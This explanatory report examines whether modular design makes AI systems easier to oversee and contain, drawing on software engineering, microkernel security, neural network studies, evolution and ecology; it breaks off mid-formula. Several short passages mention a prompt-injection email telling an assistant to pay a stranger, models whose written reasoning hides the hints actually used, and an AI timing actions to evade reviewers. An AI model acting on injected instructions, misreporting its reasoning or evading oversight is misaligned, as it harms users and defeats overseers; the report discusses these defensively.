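# Does Architectural Modularity Make AI Systems Easier to Oversee and Contain?

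## What modularity means and what it is supposed to make easier

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of modules, which are parts whose elements interact strongly with one another but affect the rest of the system only weakly, through limited channels. An interface is the channel through which one module affects another, together with any rules on what may pass. This vocabulary comes from engineering. The Open Group's *Product Architecture* describes the most modular kind of product as one in which exactly one building block carries out each function and the blocks have only a few well-defined interactions. The opposite is an integral design, which spreads each function over several blocks.

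*Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) gives three reasons for dividing products into modules: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to leave room for an uncertain future. Safety is not one of them, so the idea that modules would also make an AI system easier to supervise and confine extends an old design argument to a new purpose and needs separate evidence.

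Much of current AI tends not to be modular. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) complain in *Beyond Monolithic Models* that developers often combine perception, reasoning and decision-making into one opaque structure. Here, a monolithic system means one with no internal boundaries that its designers can inspect or enforce.

### An assistant that reads email and pays bills

Suppose a household wants software that reads its email and pays the bills it finds there. A developer could build this as one language model (a neural network trained to predict and produce text) that reads the whole inbox, works out what the household owes and sends instructions to the bank. Or the developer could build three modules: a reader, a planner and a payer. The reader receives the emails and fills in a form for each bill with the payee, amount, due date and invoice number. The planner receives the forms and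 the account balance, but never the emails, and chooses which bills to pay and when. The payer receives only the planner's orders. It checks each payee against a list the household has approved and refuses any sum above a limit. Only the payer has access to the bank.

The form is a narrow interface, meaning that it lets through little information and a person or a simple program can check all of it. Suppose an email contains a sentence telling the assistant to ignore its owner and send €400 to a stranger. In the one-model design, that sentence enters the same stream of text as the owner's instructions, and the model may act on it. In the three-part design, the form has no field that could carry this sentence. The attacker may still get the reader to fill in the form with a false payee and sum, which the payer's list then has to catch.

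Schuler and colleagues consider a similar case, a company assistant that answers questions and triggers workflows under changing rules about access and approval. If the model learned a rule in training, developers may have to retrain it to change the rule, then test everything again. If the rule is in prompts (the written instructions developers give a model), it is easy to edit, but nobody has defined what to test afterwards. If a checkpoint between modules enforces the rule, developers can change it there, test the messages that cross the checkpoint, and go back to the old version if something breaks. This is a design proposal without measurements to support it.

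The household would want both oversight and containment. Oversight is people's ability to find out what a system is doing and why, in time to correct it. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) describes it similarly, as "the capacity to monitor, interpret, and intervene". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that an overseer must be prepared for the job and in a position to do it, which would rule out a householder who taps "approve" forty times a month without seeing any of the bills.

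Containment means keeping a fault, an intrusion or a dangerous ability from having effects beyond a set boundary. It matters because oversight cannot address every risk, which is why *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) places human oversight inside a larger structure of risk management. A €500 limit on the payer contains the planner's mistakes even if nobody learns why the planner made them. A complete log of everything the one-model assistant did would help people oversee it but would not limit the effects of its mistakes.

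### How neural networks compute and learn

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable multipliers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, one for each unit, or artificial neuron. Activations depend on the input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training.

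Training sets the weights. Developers choose a loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and compute its gradient, which measures how much *L* would rise or fall if each weight *w* changed slightly. They move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss (*w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step) and repeat this many times.

If the reader, planner and payer are neural networks that compute the functions *r*, *p* and *y*, the assistant computes *y*(*p*(*r*(email))). End-to-end training measures one loss on the final payment and adjusts the weights of all three modules to reduce it. Separate training gives each module its own loss, such as a measure of whether the reader copied the amount correctly. A developer can train a modular system either way, but a form made of words and digits complicates end-to-end training because gradients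 do not pass directly through discrete symbols.

Joint training tends to raise coupling, which is how quickly and surely a change in one part forces a change in another. If a developer alters how an early stage represents a supplier's name, every later stage receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Schuler and colleagues describe this as "changing anything changes everything," a slogan they take from earlier work on machine learning software.

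A mixture of experts is a network in which a router sends each piece of input to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Developers use this design largely to save computation, and they usually train the router and the experts together on one loss. Despite their name, the experts need not specialise in subjects that a person would recognise.

Researchers use ablation to learn what a part of a network does. They switch the part off and see which abilities disappear. The most demanding version, called a double dissociation, comes from neuroscience. Damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse.

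A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. It resembles a message between modules, but the model's activations also carry information, and the text can be misleading. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, cites cases in which models' written reasoning gave a logical argument for answers that were actually based on hints the models should not have used.

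### Built in parts, trained in parts, doing separate jobs

Someone who calls an AI system modular may mean that its designers built it in parts, that they trained it in parts, or that its parts do separate jobs. Definitions in the research literature differ in similar ways. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines a module as a group of units with dense connections inside and sparse ones outside, which is structural modularity. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looks instead for functional modules, by finding the subset of a network's weights that a given task requires. In this report, a system is functionally modular if damage to one part impairs one ability and spares the others. Variants of the email assistant show that a system can have any one of the three properties without the other two.

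Suppose a developer builds the reader, planner and payer as three networks with thin links between them, then trains all three end-to-end on whether the right payment comes out. The loss does not reward a division of labour. Because the reader receives the most information, it may learn to choose the payment itself and encode that choice in a field meant for something else, such as the last digits of the invoice number. The planner would then only relay the choice. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tested how wiring relates to function in simple networks whose degree of separation the experimenters could set, and found that only extreme separation in the wiring produced separation in function.

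Another developer starts with one densely wired network, trains a first block of weights on reading bills, freezes it, then trains a second block on scheduling and a third on payment orders. Although the blocks were trained separately, their signals mix at every layer, so there is no boundary to inspect, and switching off one block may ruin all three abilities.

A third developer trains one undivided network end-to-end, and ablation later shows that reading and paying rely on different mechanisms. This is plausible. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) studied recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. These networks process an input step by step and carry a memory forward. The paper compared two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is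 stronger.

In networks that used a curved function called tanh, ablating individual units did not separate the two tasks at all, giving a double-dissociation score of 0.00. The researchers then treated the activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit, and searched for a different set of axes. Ablating along rotated axes raised the score to 0.37, and allowing axes that were not at right angles raised it to 0.47. Networks that used another curved function, softplus, scored 0.59 on individual units alone. The tanh networks therefore did separate the two tasks, but along directions that cut across all the neurons. This result is useful for finding modules in a network that was not built with them, but the researchers had to know which two tasks to look for. Nothing in such a network keeps the tasks separate if training continues.

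These differences determine which benefits a designer can count on. A payer with no connection to the inbox cannot read it, however the payer was trained, so that protection depends only on structure. Whether the labels on the planner's forms are accurate depends on function. If the developer trained the modules separately, a new reader that fills in the same form has a fair chance of working with the old planner.

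### Four promises

The case for modular AI comes down to four promises, each of which only means something in comparison with an integrated system of similar ability:

1. Faults stay local. When the reader misreads a bill, the error spreads less far than the same error would inside one model.
2. People can read the messages between parts. Someone who sees only the forms and payment orders can spot a wrong payment and tell which module caused it.
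3. People can check the parts one at a time. Approving the reader, the planner and the payer separately gives good grounds for trusting the assistant.
4. People can remove parts. Taking out the payer ends the ability to pay, and leaves reading and planning as good as before.

Local faults and removable parts would help containment, while readable messages and separate checks would mostly help oversight. An experimenter could test whether faults stay local by planting errors in the reader and counting the wrong payments that result. The experimenter could test whether messages are readable by giving a monitor only the messages and measuring how well it predicts what the assistant will do. The reader that hides its verdict in an invoice number would fail this second test, even though every form looks tidy. A form with no hidden content does have an advantage over a chain of thought, because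 the payer receives only the order and nothing omitted from it can influence the payment.

*Trust by design* (2026) takes separate checking furthest. It proposes that a system, each run of the system and the argument for its correctness should all share the same modular structure, and illustrates this with a company's refund department. Schuler and colleagues hope for something similar when software changes, so that developers would re-test only the altered module and the interfaces next to it. They also concede that a checkpoint makes the declared interface checkable but does not guarantee all the reasoning downstream.

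However, modules that each work correctly can still form a system that fails. Suppose the reader turns every payment reminder into a form, the planner orders payment for every form on time, and the payer accepts each order because the payee is on the list and the sum is small. If three reminders arrive for the same bill, the household pays it three times even though each module meets its specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to research arguing that individually safe AI agents can likewise form an unsafe system, even when no attacker is involved.

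Being able to remove a module matters less for abilities that depend on outside access. The developer of the one-model assistant can also end its payments by cancelling its access to the bank, because that access is itself an interface. Removal matters more for abilities stored in the weights, such as knowing how to write a convincing fake invoice, because there is no access to cancel. Developers can try "unlearning", which is further training that suppresses the ability, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that even the best tamper-resistant versions withstand only several hundred steps of training aimed at undoing them. If the knowledge were in a separate module, the developer could remove it by leaving that module out, provided the other modules had not learned it too.

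### The counterclaim

Critics of modular design reply that integrated systems perform better and will therefore displace modular ones. The email assistant shows why this is plausible. If a supplier writes "please pay only once the boiler has arrived", the form has no field for that condition, so the planner pays too early. A single model reading the whole message could delay the payment. It could also detect a sudden change in a familiar supplier's writing style, which may be a sign of fraud. Integration can therefore sometimes help safety too, although reading the whole message also exposes the model to an attacker's instructions. End-to-end training also lets each part adjust to the others' habitual errors.

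A safer design's capability tax is the performance it loses or the extra computing it needs. If the tax is high, customers buy the integrated product and don't benefit from the modular one's safety. Even Schuler and colleagues, who call monolithic design an "anti-pattern", accept that AI has advanced through ever-larger models.

Even if integrated systems perform better, they may not displace modular ones. That depends on how much performance modularity sacrifices and how much buyers will pay for reliability, and some designers of critical systems do choose to divide the work. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes power-system deployments that split a single agent into planning, execution and validation roles, and supercomputing systems that separate crash detection from recovery. These choices show what designers expect from modules, but they are weaker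 evidence than a measured drop in failures. The same disagreement arises over self-driving cars, where Waymo and Tesla have taken different approaches, and over researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to assemble advanced AI from many bounded services.

In *The Singapore Consensus*, safety researchers list the design of modular, easily monitored systems as a research direction and give two ways such systems could improve oversight. The first is that people can more easily monitor the information passing between subsystems. The second, which goes beyond the four promises, is that no single part may understand enough of its situation to evade oversight strategically if developers split a goal-directed system into subsystems with narrow tasks and no direct knowledge of each other. For example, a planner that knows nothing about who reviews the payments cannot time a transfer to avoid the reviewers.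 The document adds that "limited empirical research has been conducted" on how controllable different modular systems are, and calls for researchers to design and test some.

The 2026 edition has no such entry in its chapter on control. It mentions building systems from smaller verified components among methods it describes as currently neither common nor practical for the most advanced AI systems.

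## How narrow interfaces limit the spread of faults

The hope that faults will stay local goes back at least to 1962, when Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and early AI, set out a theory of weakly linked parts. Software engineers have since gathered evidence on how changes and faults spread through real programs.

### Weak links slow a disturbance down

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Inside, good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature initially varies widely between cubicles, then a few hours later the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the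 temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

Simon represents the heat flow as a matrix in which each coefficient *r*ᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat passes from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large coefficients form square blocks along the diagonal, and every other entry is smaller than a small number ε. In a system with this kind of matrix, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. A room therefore responds to the average temperature of the room next door, not to the temperatures of individual cubicles there. Once temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

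Both properties would help someone overseeing an AI system by giving them time to react and less to watch. Simon suspected that complex systems without such a structure may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding".

However, heat from a broken radiator eventually reaches every room. If a wall conducts heat at a hundredth of the rate of a partition, a temperature difference across it takes roughly a hundred times as long to fade. This delay helps only if somebody turns off the radiator in the meantime. Such spare time is also important in Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. Heat also thins out as it spreads, but information need not. A payment order of a few dozen characters can empty a bank account. The designer of an email assistant therefore has to limit what a message can cause, as well as how much information it can carry.

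### Hiding a design decision

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) considers a different kind of disturbance, a programmer's change of mind. Its example is a program that produces an index. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and prints all the resulting lines in alphabetical order. "Cats eat fish" also yields "eat fish Cats" and "fish Cats eat", so people can look up the line by any of its words.

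Parnas thought most programmers would make each step of the process a module, with modules for input, shifting, sorting and output, and a master module to run them in order. These modules work directly on the same tables in the computer's memory. In his alternative design, only a line-storage module contains the details of how the text is stored. The other modules call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word of line seven.

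Parnas then considered changes that a programmer might want to make later. Packing the characters into memory differently would mean rewriting every module of the step-by-step design, but only one module of the alternative. A new way of recording the shifted lines would affect three modules in the step-by-step design and one in the alternative. A new input format would affect one module in either design. He called his principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the rest, and its interface exposes as little as possible of how the module works.

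By this standard, the email assistant is badly divided, because its reader, planner and payer are the steps of a flowchart. If a supplier starts to bill in instalments, the form needs a new field and the developer may have to change all three modules. But this division also separates the inbox from the bank, a safety benefit that Parnas was not looking for. The boundaries that best contain an attack may therefore differ from those that best limit the changes a redesign requires.

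Parnas also points out that his two designs could produce identical programs once assembled. Frequent calls between modules slow a program down, so he suggests using a tool that merges the modules' code, after which the separation may not be visible in the final program. Information hiding therefore limits how far an edit spreads while people are writing the software, but it does not by itself stop a faulty sorting routine from overwriting the stored text when the program runs.

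### Counting how far a change can travel

Propagation cost measures how far changes can spread. It is the share of ordered pairs of components in which a change to one can reach the other, directly or through a chain of links, counting each component as reaching itself. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2013) calculates it from a matrix *V* that has an entry for each pair, equal to 1 if the change can reach the other component and 0 if it cannot. For *N* components, the propagation cost is the sum of the entries divided by *N*².

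Nine components make 81 ordered pairs, counting each component paired with itself. If every component is linked to every other, a change anywhere can reach all nine, so the propagation cost is 81/81, or 1. If the components are instead divided into groups A, B and C, with three fully linked components in each and no links between groups, a change can reach only the three components in its own group. The propagation cost is then 27/81, or 1/3.

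If one-way links are then added to carry changes from A to B and from B to C, the three components in A reach all nine, those in B reach six and those in C still reach three. That makes 27 + 18 + 9 = 54 pairs and a cost of about 0.67. Adding a single link from C back to A lets every component reach every other and returns the cost to 1. In the email assistant, the developer would create such a loop by letting the reader consult the payer's record of past payments. That might well be a sensible feature, but an error in any module could then eventually affect all of them.

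The measure ignores the strength of links, so it counts the weak links Simon described the same as strong ones. If an error in the closed loop always spread throughout any group it reached but had only a 10% chance of crossing each link to the next group, it would affect on average 3 + 0.3 + 0.03 = 3.33 of the nine components, or 37%. The propagation cost would still be 1, although the system would behave almost like three isolated groups.

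*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) compared Linux, an open-source operating system, with the first version of the Mozilla web browser, which a company had developed. Linux was more modular, but Mozilla became more modular than Linux after its developers reorganised the code. The researchers describe their results as exploratory, and a browser and an operating system do different jobs. In a later study, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak acknowledge that earlier work of this kind had not compared similar products, and they match products by function and size.

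*Hidden Structure* also measures how the redesign changed Mozilla's core, the largest group of files that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly. The core shrank from 33% of the program's files to 15%. The files that the core relied on fell from 13% to 3%, while the files that relied on the core grew from 27% to 46%. By these figures, a change to a core file could reach about 60% of the program both before and after the redesign, but the share of files with such a reach fell from 46% to 18%.

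Programmers would have had trouble seeing this in the code. On a standard measure of direct links, the early Mozilla scored 5.39 and an unnamed commercial program 4.86, yet the commercial program's core contained only 3.5% of its files. The folder structure didn't show which files were in the core either. In one version of Linux, the 118 core files were spread over eight of the ten top-level directories. Baldwin and colleagues take this to mean that a change to one core file may affect others in seemingly remote parts of the system.

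### What an enforced boundary adds

Linux did fairly well in that comparison, but security researchers use it as their standard example of a monolithic operating system. Although Linux programmers organise their code in modules, most of it runs inside the kernel, the part of an operating system that has the hardware's full privileges. Code in the kernel can bypass any security check, and a bug in a driver for a rarely used device can crash the whole machine, even if no other file depends on that driver.

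A microkernel is a kernel that does only what needs full privileges. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as separate programs called servers, which exchange messages through the kernel. Each server has its own memory and only the permissions its job requires. The Linux kernel had about 26 million lines of code in 2018, while the seL4 microkernel had about 9,000.

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, estimated how much this separation would help. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public database rated as critical in late 2017, and considered what each would have allowed in a hypothetical system with all of Linux's functions built on seL4. Their test case was a bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the display. Two of the researchers judged each vulnerability independently, and the third settled disagreements. They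 assumed the worst about what an attacker could do with each one. Three vulnerabilities had too little documentation to classify, which left 112.

| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by separation alone | 33 | 29% |
| Removed if the kernel is also proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but data can still leak or change | 43 | 38% |
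| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless USB devices. An arithmetic mistake let an attacker send a packet that overwrote memory, which on Linux could give the attacker control of the kernel. In the imagined system, the attacker would control only the driver, which could communicate with the Wi-Fi server and do little else. One of the 12 flaws was a mistake in how Linux handled memory permissions. Any kernel has to handle these itself, so separation would not help, but a mathematical proof that the kernel matches its specification would rule out the mistake.

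Biggs and colleagues stress that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure includes the 43 that would still let an attacker read or alter data, because the attacker would no longer control the whole machine. A stricter count, of only the flaws that would disappear or deprive the application of one service, gives 57% with a proved kernel and 46% without one.

These numbers probably overstate the benefit of separation. They are expert judgements about a system that nobody had built, and the experts work on seL4. They assume that applications protect themselves, for example by encrypting whatever they send, which most existing applications do not fully do. They also leave out the new flaws that a redesign would introduce, because they are based on a list of Linux's flaws. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes that commercial systems based on microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities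 too. Still, separation would make some difference unless the estimates are very wrong.

One of the five unaffected flaws was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which needed access to an internal connection between components. Through that connection, an attacker could replace the phone's start-up software and take control before the kernel was running. The attack would have left the boundary around the driver intact, because it used access the driver needed for its ordinary work. The email assistant's payer has the same problem, since it must be able to move money to do its job. So do AI agents whose tasks require broad permissions.

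Early microkernels were slow, and IBM lost about $2 billion on one such project. Newer designs exchange messages much faster. *Why change the kernel ...?* (Heiser, 2025) considers a demanding workload with 61,000 requests to the system per second. If each request needs two extra round trips of 1,000 processor cycles each, the separation uses 122 million cycles a second, or about 4% of one 3 GHz processor core. This is a rough calculation by an advocate of microkernels, but it suggests that separation now slows conventional software only slightly. The result does not carry over to neural networks, where a narrow interface reduces capability mainly by limiting the information that later modules receive.

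Small modules are also easier to prove correct. According to *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), the original proof of seL4 took about 12 person-years, and the effort grows with the square of the amount of code. If proving *n* lines takes *c*·*n*² hours, then proving *k* equal modules separately takes *k*·*c*·(*n*/*k*)² = *c*·*n*²/*k*. Splitting the code into ten modules would therefore reduce the work to a tenth. Those figures describe proofs written by hand, and the saving holds only if the ten proofs can be combined into one about the whole system.

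### Proving a whole from its parts

The standard way to combine such proofs is assume-guarantee reasoning. If part 1 has property *P* whenever assumption *A* holds, and part 2 guarantees *A*, then the two parts together have property *P*. Engineers write this as follows, where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the parts and "true" means that no assumption is needed:

⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*P*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*A*⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⟨*P*⟩

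A household that receives three reminders for the same bill might pay it three times. To prevent this, the developer could make the payer refuse any order whose payee and invoice number match an earlier payment. This prevents duplicate payments only if all orders for the same bill carry the same payee and invoice number, an assumption that none of the original specifications included. Even if the planner copies these details unchanged, the developer still has to show that the reader always extracts them correctly.

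Proofs about individual modules need extra care when the modules depend on each other in a loop. A developer might prove that the reader works correctly as long as the payer's records are right, and that the records are right as long as the reader works correctly. Both proofs would still hold in a system where the reader and the records are both wrong. The usual fix is to start from a correct state and show that each module is right at every step if the other was right at all earlier steps.

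The developer may be able to prove *A* if the reader is an ordinary program that scans a barcode. To prove it for a neural network, the developer first has to define the correct invoice number for every possible email, including those with badly scanned attachments and letters that mention two bills. Developers use a neural network for this job largely because nobody can write such a definition.

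*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from the images and passes the estimate to a conventional controller. The researchers left the network out of the analysis, so they didn't have to specify what it should do with every image. They calculated the weakest assumption about its outputs that would keep the rest of the system safe, meaning the full set of output sequences that any network could produce without causing a violation. A developer can use this assumption to monitor the network's outputs during operation. The method works because the interface is narrow, and a few numbers describing position are far easier to reason about than an image. It does not prove that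 the network will satisfy the assumption.

Developers can usually offer only a statistical guarantee instead. Schuler and colleagues propose that contracts for learned modules state properties such as how well calibrated the outputs are, as well as which fields they contain. If the reader gets 99% of bills right and its errors are independent, a household with 40 bills a month still has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33% chance of at least one error each month. The 99% also applies only to emails like those in the test, and an attacker can write the rare kind that the reader gets wrong.

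The developer can make *P* depend less on the reader by enforcing a cruder rule at the boundary. For example, the payer could reject a second payment of the same amount to the same payee within 30 days. This would catch most duplicates even if the reader garbled the invoice number, but it would also block some legitimate payments.

A guarantee about a module may also no longer hold after the module is retrained. D. Sculley and colleagues coined the slogan "changing anything changes everything" for a related problem. Machine learning systems entangle their inputs, so changing one input alters how the model uses all the others.

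Suppose, for example, that the planner predicts next month's bank balance by taking a weighted average of two forecasts, one from the bank and one from a budgeting app. Their errors are independent, and each has a variance of 1, so the best weights are 0.5 each. If the bank improves its forecast and its error variance falls to 0.25, training will move the weights to 0.8 for the bank and 0.2 for the app. The app's influence has then fallen by more than half although nobody changed the app, and earlier tests of how the planner responds to it are out of date.

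An enforced boundary between the two forecasts would not prevent this, because the change spreads through training rather than through a message. The developer could keep the change local by freezing the planner's old weights. The error variance would then fall from 0.5 to about 0.31, whereas retraining would lower it to 0.2.

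## What modularity does for living systems

Living systems are often modular. Animals have separate hearts and livers, and many of the networks inside cells consist of clusters of parts that interact mostly with one another. Modularity may have evolved because it saves material or speeds up adaptation, rather than because it protects organisms from damage. If so, its abundance in nature is no evidence that it contains damage in organisms or would do so in AI systems. Biologists have separate evidence on why modularity evolves and on whether it contains damage.

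### Mutations with fewer side effects

In 1996, the biologists Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg argued that modularity limits the side effects of mutations. One gene often affects several traits. Suppose a mutation strengthens an animal's jaw but also alters nine unrelated traits, and each of those changes has an even chance of doing harm. Only one in 512 (2⁹) such mutations will do no harm. If the genes that shape the jaw affect little else, far more of the mutations that strengthen it will be useful. Similarly, Parnas wanted programmers to be able to change one hidden decision without rewriting the rest of the program.

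This explains why modularity is useful, but not how it arose. Modularity mainly improves evolvability, the ability to adapt quickly to new environments, but natural selection acts on how well organisms survive and reproduce now. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, point out that selection for evolvability is therefore indirect at best, and may be too weak to explain how much modularity exists in nature.

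### Goals that vary in modular ways

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon suggested in 2005 that changing environments supply the missing pressure toward modularity, provided that each new goal combines the same subgoals in a different way. They called these goals "modularly varying" and tested the idea by simulating evolution. In such a simulation, a program randomly alters a population of small neural networks, copies those that perform best, and repeats this for many generations.

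The networks received an image of eight pixels, in which certain patterns in the left or right half counted as objects. Networks whose goal was always to report whether both halves contained an object did not divide into modules. When the goal kept switching between detecting objects in both halves and detecting an object in either half, the networks developed one module for each half and a small final part that combined their answers. Only the final part had to change after a switch.

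To compare such networks, researchers use a modularity score called *Q*. For a given division of a network into modules, *Q* is the share of links that fall inside modules, minus the share that would do so if the links were random but every node kept the same number of them:

*Q* = Σₛ [ℓₛ/*L* − (*d*ₛ/2*L*)²]

Here *L* is the number of links in the network, ℓₛ is the number inside module *s*, and *d*ₛ is the number of link ends attached to that module's nodes. A program searches for the division with the highest *Q*. For example, a network might have two groups of four nodes, with each node linked to the other three in its group and a single link joining the groups. Twelve of the 13 links, or 92%, lie inside a group, compared with an expected 50%, so *Q* is about 0.42. If every node linked to every other, the best possible score would be 0. *Q* measures structural rather than functional modularity.

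Later evidence on Kashtan and Alon's theory is mixed. In the simulations of *Facilitated Variation*, modularly varying goals produced networks in which a small mutation could greatly change one module while barely affecting the others. This prepared the networks for new goals only if those goals were related to the old ones. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, found that bacteria from more variable habitats tend to have more modular networks of chemical reactions. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) disputes that evidence. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated hosts and parasites evolving against each other and found that alternating targets did not increase modularity under any settings.

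In 2022, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people new to the field, tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's eight-pixel experiment. The team's networks did not become modular under either fixed or alternating goals, across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules. The team used a simpler method than Kashtan and Alon for choosing which networks reproduce, and had not yet tried their other experiment, on logic circuits. Clune and colleagues obtained modular networks from alternating goals, so the effect may depend on details of the simulation.

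The team's explanation was that repeated switching between the same two goals can favour a non-modular network that is good at that one switch. Modular networks would then have an advantage only when the next goal is new. If this is right, a developer who wants modules would have to keep inventing tasks that share subtasks but never repeat.

Other theories explain the evolution of modularity without fluctuating goals. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner (2010) start from the fact that the same genes must produce different patterns of activity in different parts of a body. Modules let a new pattern evolve without disrupting the old ones.

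### A price on connections

Clune and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, which is that connections use up resources. An animal has to grow and maintain nerve fibres and power the signals they carry, and longer fibres also cause longer delays. They used the eight-pixel task with a fixed goal. In one version of the simulation, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This cost affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance still mattered more. They ran each version 50 times, with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations. The numbers below are medians, except for the share of runs.

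| Measure | Correct answers only | With a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation tests started from networks that already performed perfectly. When the researchers searched more widely, they found perfect networks at every level of modularity, which helps explain why selection for performance alone does not produce modules. Penalizing connections pushed the population towards networks with low penalties, and the high-performing networks with the lowest penalties were modular. Merely making mutations ten times more likely to delete a connection than to add one did not have this effect.

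These modular networks gave more correct answers than the non-modular ones. Clune and colleagues attribute this to an easier search, because networks with fewer connections have fewer numbers to get right. They accept the usual view that the best possible non-modular design beats the best possible modular one. Parter and colleagues likewise report that if the goal stays constant, an initially modular network soon evolves connections that make it less modular and fitter. The capability lost to modularity may therefore grow as training methods get better at finding the best design.

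The wiring separated left from right in 56% of the 50 runs but not in the other 22, even though the task divides neatly in two. Connection costs raised *Q* even when the task, reporting whether any four pixels were on, had no natural division. A developer could therefore add a wiring cost, see *Q* rise, and still not have modules that match the subtasks.

Related simulations suggest further benefits. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also lead to hierarchy, meaning modules built out of smaller modules, and that hierarchy speeds up adaptation even after controlling for modularity. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, found that modular networks forget less of what they have learned when they learn new skills. All this work used very small networks,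 with at most 23 nodes in the eight-pixel task.

### Whether modules contain damage

None of these explanations requires modules to contain damage. Ecologists began to suspect in the 1970s that they do, but according to a commentary by Sales-Pardo (2017), experimental evidence was lacking until *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz et al., 2017).

Their experiment kept hundreds of springtails, tiny soil arthropods, in a network of containers where they could move freely between linked ones. The researchers drastically cut the population in one container and measured how far the effects spread. In highly modular networks, the damage stayed within the disturbed module. In a mathematical model of the same system, more modular networks supported fewer animals in total when there were no disturbances. But even a small local disturbance was enough to offset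 this loss, because most of the network escaped the damage.

A field experiment off the island of Capraia gave a similar result. Researchers cleared some patches in networks of seaweed so that an invasive algal turf could spread from them, then monitored the networks every summer from 2019 to 2023. *Modularity Buffers the Spread of Spatial Perturbations in Macroalgal Networks* reports that modularity limited the spread.

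However, links between populations can also help, because animals from a healthy patch can repopulate an empty one by the same route that damage would travel. *Habitat connectivity buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations* used the same species of springtail and found that links protected populations from drought. In *Connectivity, non-random extinction and ecosystem function in experimental metacommunities*, Staddon, Lindo and colleagues (2010) isolated patches of a miniature ecosystem, and its largest predators died out. In the model from *Food-web complexity, meta-community complexity and community stability* (Mougi and Kondoh, 2016), linking more local food webs together made them more stable.

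Modularity therefore helps most when damage is local and spreads by contact, and can do harm when the parts need each other to recover. The same tradeoff applies to the email assistant. A planner that received the original emails could catch the reader's mistakes, but it would also receive any instructions an attacker had put in them. The assistant's designer can make the interface selective, an option the springtails lacked, by letting the planner send a form back for a second reading without receiving the email itself.

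### May's stability condition

In food webs, damage spreads between species through feeding. Daniel Stouffer and Jordi Bascompte reported in 2011 that dividing a food web into compartments helps its species persist. *Modularity and stability in ecological communities* (Grilli, Rogers and Allesina, 2016) extended a result that Robert May published in 1972 and reached a less favourable conclusion about modularity. May showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, whereas ecologists in the 1950s had come to believe that complexity makes ecosystems stable, as *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* recounts.

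May considered an ecosystem in equilibrium and asked whether it would return there after a small disturbance. Suppose it has *S* species, and any two of them interact with probability *C*. The strengths of the interactions are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each species also regulates itself, for instance because a crowded population runs short of space, and *d* is the strength of this pull back towards its normal size. The disturbance dies out if

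σ√(*SC*) < *d*

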